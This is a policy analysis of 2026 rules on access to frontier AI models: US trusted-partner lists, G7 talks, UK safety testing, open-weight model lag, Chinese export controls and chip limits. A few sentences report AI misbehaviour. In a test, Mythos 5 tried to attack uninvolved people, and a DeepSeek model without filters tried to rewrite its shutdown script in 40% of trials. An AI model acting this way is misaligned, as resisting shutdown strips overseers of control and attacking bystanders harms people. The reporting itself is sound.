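OpenAI went through something like this queue before the government had written any rules for it. The administration asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. Fortune (2026) describes them as approved by the US government, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. At a briefing on 26 June, OpenAI executives said that the promised voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use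 Them*. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

KEYT, an American broadcaster, described confusion in the industry over who was in charge, since the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had sent the order to Anthropic. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because officials can choose who sees a preview without formally approving the launch.

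On 4 August officials met the large developers to finish the framework. It covers only closed models, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), so a developer that publishes its weights faces no such review. The White House did not publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its release, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave the big companies. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described what outsiders did not know about it.

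American companies were also struggling with the secrecy around the trusted-partner programme. Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A ministry in Jakarta has little chance of getting on the list if firms with lobbyists in Washington can't work out how to do it.

### Whether the system is voluntary

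The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing. It concedes that no single step would be enough, but says the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps pick the early users and influences the date of public release. The argument relies heavily on timing. Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement on 2 June, Commerce imposed one on Anthropic on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later, knowing what had happened to its competitor. Adam Conner wrote both this critique and the October article on open questions, so the two don't independently confirm each other. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray had reached a similar view in June, when its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

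The administration maintains that participation is voluntary, and the order's disclaimer, which also covers preclearance and permits, supports this. A developer that declined to take part would break no published rule. Some evidence also suggests that fear does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Axios cites a source who said the company had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut down its models. Even so, Altman told employees in a memo that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", which suggests that OpenAI may not have chosen it freely.

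The critics' account of how companies behave is the more convincing one. Commerce had shown that it could take a model away from every foreign customer in an evening, and a developer that wants to avoid this has good reason to agree to requests. But the arrangement may be somewhat less transparent and rule-bound than "licensing" suggests. Export licence applicants know which office to apply to, and that office has to follow rules. The trusted-partner system has no published application process or criteria, and a foreign organisation that is left out may never learn why. Anthropic, which has cooperated closely with the government since June, has itself asked for a "durable, transparent process" and for regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

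### The G7's trusted partners

Leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met at Evian in France on 15 June, three days after the order to Anthropic. Several delegations raised the matter with Commerce Secretary Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They discussed a scheme under which the United States would let trusted partners abroad use its most advanced models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

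Much depends on whether the partners are governments or companies. If Italy were a partner, its government could presumably extend access to a regional hospital or a small water company, and would have to answer to Washington for any misuse. If the partners were companies, access would depend on where large firms are located, much as it did in Glasswing, and a small ally without a firm like Samsung might get nothing. Washington can more easily police and revoke access given to companies, and American officials chose that approach for the domestic list they drew up later that month.

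President Macron of France planned to press for European access and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued at a lunch with AI executives that European use of the best models was also in America's interest, because the two sides' financial systems are connected. This argument is a good one for banks, since an attack on a clearing house in Frankfurt would soon affect New York, and the United States therefore benefits if the Germans find the vulnerability first.

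The summit's formal results were modest and gave no one access to a model. Leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they also agreed to share data and work towards common methods of assessing models. Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

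CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that Commerce let Mythos 5 go to some "trusted partners" on 26 June. Those partners were American. Four days later, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to its domestic and international partners, and in September it wrote almost the same thing about the next model, Mythos 5.1. Nothing made public by early December suggests that the G7 governments completed a scheme with members and rules.

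Anthropic made it easier for foreign security teams to seek access in the autumn by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. Its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites security teams to apply for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and life scientists have a separate programme. A French or Brazilian team can apply without waiting for its government to reach an agreement with Washington, though outsiders cannot see how often foreign applicants succeed.

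### Britain's early access

Governments also want access to models before release so that they can test them. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this testing since 2023 with the developers' voluntary cooperation. It took part in the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it had access to Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a test from that month in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute had the model only weeks after the export order ended, when Anthropic had announced the model's return only to American organisations.

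Then in early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This had never happened before with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The reason came out on 24 September, when it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's work on Fable 5, unless American testers had gone first then too.

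The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that quickly finds unknown flaws is more dangerous before those flaws are fixed, and every additional user increases the risk that its findings could leak. But the argument is much weaker for a government laboratory in a country with which the United States routinely shares intelligence than for a commercial customer. The institute might also find a fault that American testers had missed, and it is best to find such faults before the model is released.

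On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. The June order does not forbid such sharing. Conner lists whether the August framework permits it as an open question, and outsiders cannot answer it while the text is secret. For now the institute's early access seems to depend on an informal decision that officials have already changed twice.

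### How long everyone else waits

A delay of a few weeks does a different kind of harm from permanent exclusion. The gaps in 2026 varied a lot.

| Model | First users | Wider access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, early April | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, from 2 June | About eight weeks |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, 9 June; after the shutdown, US organisations from 26 June | British testers in July; no public date for other foreign partners | Unknown |
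| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners, 26 June | Clearance for general launch, 8 July | About two weeks |
| Mythos 5.1 | US organisations, early September | Vetted organisations by application, by 9 November | About two months at most |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations by application, 9 November | No general release | No separate wait for foreigners announced |

Foreign Glasswing partners still had the Mythos Preview while they waited, so they were one model behind. Ordinary foreign users did better, because Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available while it still restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

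Being one model behind can become permanent if it happens with every release. Anthropic released new Mythos models in June, September and November, so a two-month delay would leave a foreign security team with the older model for most of the year. On CyScenarioBench, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, a large difference for one release. But Anthropic reports a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, with its safeguards off. A foreign team allowed to use Opus 5.5 for advanced security work might do better than an American team still using Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September.

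Some American advantages remain. On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams through GovCloud, an Amazon service for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). A city government in Ohio can now run the model there, while its counterpart in Lyon has to apply through the general programme and satisfy French data rules by itself. This is inconvenient, but Lyon can still get access.

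Companies' own rules on countries and ownership account for most of the lasting exclusions, which fall chiefly on China and the firms it controls. The government's early-access arrangements have given Americans access weeks or months before foreigners. So far, neither has given allies as a group clearly better access than non-aligned states. India got the Mythos Preview in the same week as France and Japan, and in September Britain's government testers had no more access to Mythos 5.1 than a company in Dubai did.

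## How far open-weight models are a substitute

A security team in Lyon or Nairobi that is waiting for access to Mythos can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without anyone's permission. For security work, GLM-5.3 is roughly as capable as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. The difference is probably smaller in ordinary office work, where many users would hardly notice it. But a lag of a few months matters more when closed models are improving quickly. Beijing has also begun to set conditions on releasing the strongest Chinese models abroad.

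### What a download gives a state

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model gets a copy that nobody can recall, and can retrain it on its own case files without sending them abroad. Licences seldom prevent this. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Some open models come with more conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, classes Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. A developer could sue over a breach, but that would probably worry a company more than a state.

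A ministry that downloads a Chinese open-weight model has no supplier obliged to fix its faults. The developer of a closed model can correct it on its own servers, which updates it for every customer at once. The ministry has to find the next version, if there is one, test it and repeat any retraining. It also has to do without the strongest abilities, and several groups have tried to measure how much it loses.

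### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's main estimate, from 29 May 2026, is that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

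Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6 on the index. That is above GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and was already five months old when Kimi came out. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous, and the average lag rises to six months when Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score outright.

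The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. So the gap in points looks like more than four months of progress, and the generous rule probably explains much of the mismatch.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking and cyber defence. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap had narrowed. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. A model that matches the closed frontier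 of February lacks those gains, so a four-month lag understates the difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

*Open-weight models* lists Epoch's newer figures for particular skills. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses questions about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

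The lag in months and the gap in points can give quite different impressions of the same model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in mid-June. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 stood at 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the best closed model. (Fable 5 itself was offline at the time because of the June export order.)

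| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
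| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimates of the gap are probably too low. Epoch itself gives two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. And the leading American companies do not always release their best models, so the index leaves some of them out. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the first problem. For a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach the threshold and the first open model to do so. It found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

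Poor hosting may account for part of the extra gap that private benchmarks show. People who run these benchmarks often use an outside company to host the Chinese model, so that its developer never sees the questions, and some hosts run models badly. Even so, a planner would be wise to assume a lag of six months or more for demanding work, and to test a candidate model on the ministry's own tasks before relying on any index.

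### Why the same lag can cost more

Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every d months. If open models trail closed models by L months, they can do today what closed models could do L months ago. The task length for closed models has since doubled L/d times, so the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open model can.

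| Lag of open models | Task length doubles every 6 months | Task length doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times as long | 2.5 times as long |
| 6 months | 2 times as long | 4 times as long |
| 7 months | 2.2 times as long | 5 times as long |

If a downloaded model can finish two-hour jobs and lags the best closed model by six months, the closed model can finish four-hour jobs at the slower pace of progress and eight-hour jobs at the faster one. The capability gap is much larger at the faster pace, even though the lag is still six months. Winter-Levy and two colleagues treat the speed of progress and the frontier premium as separate variables, but acknowledge that they are not fully independent. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that faster progress raises the premium even if the lag stays the same.

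The formula assumes that the lag is the same for long and short tasks. AISI's results suggest that it is longer for long tasks, at least in cyber work, where GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long exercises. With task length doubling every three months, that three-month difference alone would double the closed model's advantage.

A lot of work comes in short pieces. If a tax office needs letters translated, open-weight and frontier models can both do it, and the gap between them doesn't matter. An office can also split a long job into short ones and have an employee check each step. It has to pay for that employee's time, so for many users the disadvantage of an open-weight model is the extra wages. The disadvantage is more serious when the work is hard to split or when the user is racing an opponent, as in a cyberattack.

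### Distillation

Chinese developers may owe part of their short lag to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The new model learns from worked solutions that its developer would otherwise have to pay experts to write or find through expensive trial and error. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

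Beijing denies the American accusations of distillation, which include Anthropic's complaint about DeepSeek. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much distillation has contributed, and whether Chinese models would be two months further behind without it or ten. The internet is full of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, so a new model can learn to write like them without anyone having copied them deliberately. The American companies can see suspicious accounts and volumes of questions, but they have a commercial interest in describing their rivals as imitators.

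Effective defences against distillation would presumably lengthen the lag. Developers can limit how many questions each customer asks, verify who their customers are, or hide a model's detailed reasoning. In the scenario that Winter-Levy and colleagues call "Chokepoint World", laboratories learn to block distillation and protect their research methods, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows rapidly. If defences raised the lag from six months to nine, and task length doubled every six months, the closed model's advantage would grow from 2 times to 2.8 times. If task length doubled every three months, the advantage would grow from 4 times to 8 times.

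The surest defence against distillation is to withhold a model, because developers cannot distil answers they cannot get. Anthropic's filters on Fable similarly restrict answers about hacking and biology, which may be one reason why open models lag further in cyber ability. But AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk by mid-2026, so the filters had not stopped Chinese developers from catching up. Governments that use Chinese models as a fallback have a stake in this dispute, though they are not party to it. If Anthropic protects Claude more effectively, the next free model that a ministry in Jakarta downloads may be weaker as a result.

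### Who uses Chinese models, and why

Developers adapt Chinese models more than any others. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 150,000 versions derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's models come second, with 83,000. These figures roughly indicate which models developers prefer, but they are a poor measure of how many people a model serves, because a derived version can be a national health service's chatbot or a student's project.

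Munga, who studies Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, says the preference comes mainly from practical needs. Providers of closed American models charge for every use and decide how far customers may change the models. A developer in Kampala or Nairobi can download Qwen, use it without paying per question and train it to handle languages that American companies have neglected. Price matters outside Africa too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, attributes the spread of Chinese models since early 2025 to their low prices and improving abilities.

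Munga's best example is Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but chose Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run, and fit on phones. Developers can also train them for speech as well as text, which is useful where many people read little. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than because they are Chinese, and might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

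Sunflower is only one case, but it is informative because the same developer switched from a Chinese model to an American one for reasons unrelated to Uganda's foreign policy. The lag behind frontier models also makes almost no difference to a service like this. A farmer who uses her phone to ask about a crop disease in Luganda needs a small model that understands Luganda, and Fable 5.2's better score on a hard science exam doesn't help her.

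Americans also use Chinese models, including in Silicon Valley. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If companies in the country with the best access to American models still choose Chinese open models for some jobs, exclusion from American models cannot alone explain why Chinese ones have spread elsewhere.

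### Faults that come with the file

A downloaded model comes without the filters that its developer runs on its own servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested one of DeepSeek's models with and without those filters. In 40% of tests without the filters, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12% of tests with them. A government that downloads the weights therefore runs the model unfiltered unless it builds its own filters. The result suggests that users who want the independence of a local copy have to do more safety work than they might expect. It is not evidence that Chinese models behave worse than American ones, because the test compares a Chinese model only with itself, and Anthropic's models have also misbehaved in tests.

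The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that an open model's trained-in refusals are also easy to bypass because nobody controls access. A hospital has no wish to misuse its own model, so the risk to it comes mainly from criminals, who can download the same one.

An open-weight model that scores well on public benchmarks may do worse on unfamiliar work, as results on private benchmarks suggest. Its reliability also depends partly on who runs it, because a badly configured copy will perform worse than the version that Epoch or AISI tested. The developer of a closed model has engineers who find configuration mistakes, but a small ministry running an open-weight model may not realise that its copy is performing worse than it should.

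Political bias is the easiest fault to notice. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 became known in early 2025 for avoiding questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Users can retrain an open model to correct such bias. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer these questions and published the result within weeks. But people can correct only the biases they think to look for. A slant on Taiwan does not affect software that assigns hospital beds, but it could matter a good deal in a history classroom or a foreign ministry's briefing notes.

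### Chinese controls on model release

The supply of Chinese models depends on Beijing's permission, which Chinese officials began to reconsider in the summer of 2026. In talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, they discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), they also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and American models such as Mythos had added to their concern. Analysts interviewed in Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) thought stricter rules might be close because models like GLM-5.2 were catching up so fast. As these models improve, Beijing has more reason to withhold them from the countries that depend on them.

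On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took this as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risk, pointing out that Xi's next theme was security and control. Chinese leaders have insisted for years on having both development and security. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

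On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It would ban the export of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Models with more than two trillion parameters (individual weights) would need an export licence, Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports. For comparison, Epoch AI describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as a one-trillion-parameter model.

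For now the draft is lenient towards open models. It exempts technology that is already public, so nobody has to withdraw Qwen or Kimi. Developers who publish weights in future would receive automatic licences. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report that the commerce ministry's spokesperson described this as export more or less on filing. But the licences would still give officials notice of each release and a procedure that they could later make slower or stricter.

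The Chinese draft treats remote use in almost the opposite way to Washington's rules in June. It requires no licence for remote use, whether through an app, a website or a customer's own software, but controls the transfer of the technology itself. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in an Indonesian government data centre, but not to let the ministry send questions to servers in China. The draft therefore requires a licence for the kind of access that would make Indonesia more independent, and none for the kind that a supplier can cut off.

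The ministry also promised easier terms for exporting technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This ties access to membership of a China-led body, at least on paper. Washington has published no comparable rule for US models. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). That would fit a policy of letting foreigners have good models while controlling the newest ones more closely.

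The public could comment until 15 November, but one part of the scheme took effect immediately. Until the new list is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, for example by selling intellectual property or licensing it for use abroad, under the commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. It said companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The account is not neutral, but the speed suggests that Beijing wanted to reassure foreign users.

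The US government has less influence over this supply. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025. These bans keep officials' data off DeepSeek's servers but do not affect a company that downloads the weights. CAISI tests the leading Chinese models, and the administration's AI Action Plan calls for exporting the whole range of American AI technology to partners. None of these measures affects model weights already stored on a server in Jakarta, though the United States controls many of the chips that could run them.

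Chinese companies may restrict releases before their government does. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that run on its servers. The tests will cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the stronger models.

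How strictly DeepSeek reviews a model before releasing its weights will depend on how the model compares with its competitors. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes three levels of review. A model that is weaker than the best existing open model in a given area needs only the standard safety assessment. One that equals or beats the best open model needs further analysis and the committee's approval. If a model reaches the closed frontier, DeepSeek can release its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety, which the company must document. DeepSeek's next model may face an easier test if Z.ai or Moonshot releases a stronger open model first. If no one does, a DeepSeek model that would close the gap with the American frontier faces the strictest rule.

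## The chips needed to run a model at home

A ministry that downloads GLM-5.3 or a Kimi model still needs chips to run it. A single eight-chip server is enough for most ministries, but a country whose office workers all use AI agents may need tens of thousands of chips. The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on who may buy American chips. Its latest rule, from November 2026, requires licences for five countries that are not American adversaries, including Thailand, a treaty ally.

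### From one server to a national service

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, fill 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs eight chips, which manufacturers sell together as one server. This leaves 128 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. Four chips would hold the weights at half a byte per parameter, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

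Beyond that minimum, the number of chips depends on how much people use the model. Suppose one million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words read and written. That is 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second. If an eight-chip server delivers 5,000 tokens a second, the service needs 47 servers, or 376 chips. Agents use far more tokens because they reread files and check their work over many steps. If each person's agents use a hundred times as many, the service needs about 37,000 chips, more than Japan's Noetra project plans to use for training.

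The figure of 5,000 tokens a second is an assumption, but DeepSeek has published measurements from its service. Over 24 hours in early 2025, it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each server therefore generated about 8,600 tokens a second on average, while processing about 31,000 input tokens a second.

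| Tokens per server per second | Chips for a million light users | Chips for a million people with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (assumed) | 376 | 37,040 |
| 8,600 (DeepSeek, tokens written only) | 216 | 21,600 |
| 39,600 (DeepSeek, tokens read and written) | 48 | 4,680 |

The last row applies if people mostly give the model long documents and ask for short answers, since reading text takes much less computation than writing it. The system had already processed and stored more than half of the text that DeepSeek's models read, which reduced the computation further.

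Even so, a government would be unwise to plan on 48 chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote much of their own software and spread each model over many servers, which processed requests in huge batches. A smaller service has fewer requests to batch. The estimate also uses daily averages, and a country in one time zone sends most of its requests during office hours, when it needs many more chips than at night. DeepSeek's model, at 671 billion parameters, is somewhat smaller than Kimi K2, the model in the example. That probably matters less, because both use only a small part of their weights for each token, 37 billion parameters for DeepSeek's model and 32 billion for Kimi K2.

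A few hundred chips per million light users therefore seems a reasonable planning figure. The estimate for agents is much less certain and could be from 5,000 to 40,000.

At an assumed $300,000 a server, the 47 servers cost about $14 million, which most governments could afford, and draw roughly half a megawatt before cooling. The 37,000 chips cost about $1.4 billion and draw nearly 50 megawatts, so they also require a new data centre and a source of electricity. A ministry with 5,000 staff who use the model lightly needs only about 1,200 tokens a second on average, which one server can deliver. Open weights therefore give a ministry that can buy a server something close to real access, but they are only a first step for a country that wants agents throughout its economy.

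### Where the chips are

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States, 15% in China and about 10% everywhere else. Its list covered only 10–20% of the world total, and secretive owners are probably under-represented. The US share is unlikely to have fallen much since then, given American companies' enormous spending in 2026.

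According to figures from Oxford University researchers, published in The New York Times in June 2025, only 32 countries had large data centres with AI chips. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Africa and South America had almost none.

Counting chips by location can make a country look better supplied than it is. If an American cloud company fills a data center near Jakarta with Nvidia chips, they count toward Indonesia's total, but the company decides who uses them. The data center gives Indonesians faster responses and keeps their data in the country, though it would not guarantee them service if Indonesia had a dispute with the US government.

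Smuggling also makes the figures for China less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Washington therefore has good reason to worry about diversion, and that concern explains much of what the government did in November 2026.

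### The three country groups of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), it largely exempted 18 allies and partners, shut out states under arms embargoes, and allowed all other countries a limited amount of computing power.

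From 2025 to 2027, the limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit came to roughly 50,000 such chips. Cautiously assuming that each chip produces 5,000 tokens a second, they could serve 133 million light users but only 1.3 million people using agents, compared with Indonesia's population of about 280 million.

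Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the limit, and that would have been enough for nearly any ministry. Companies that met American security standards could apply for larger allowances, which favoured the big American cloud providers.

The 18 countries did not match America's alliances. Twelve were in NATO, but 19 other NATO members, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, were in the middle group with India and Brazil. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was among the 18. Selection seems to have depended more on a country's export controls and its place in the chip supply chain than on its treaties. The rule was the closest the US government has come to formally ranking states by access to AI.

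The rule also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would have needed a licence to store such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and the 18 countries. Open weights were exempt. So were closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

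Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule had insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, and many of those countries had also complained.

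Separate deals replaced the groups. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company's allowance was at least about twice the computing power that the Biden rule would have given a whole country in the middle group over three years. Neither Gulf state is a treaty ally, but both have money, cheap energy and good relations with Trump. A poor country could expect much less from this approach because it had little to offer in return.

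Non-enforcement also created confusion about the rules for Chinese companies abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said this had never been allowed, because the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force. But Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them.

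### The rule of November 2026

Commerce tried to stop such rentals on 16 November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Unusually, other parts of the government wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

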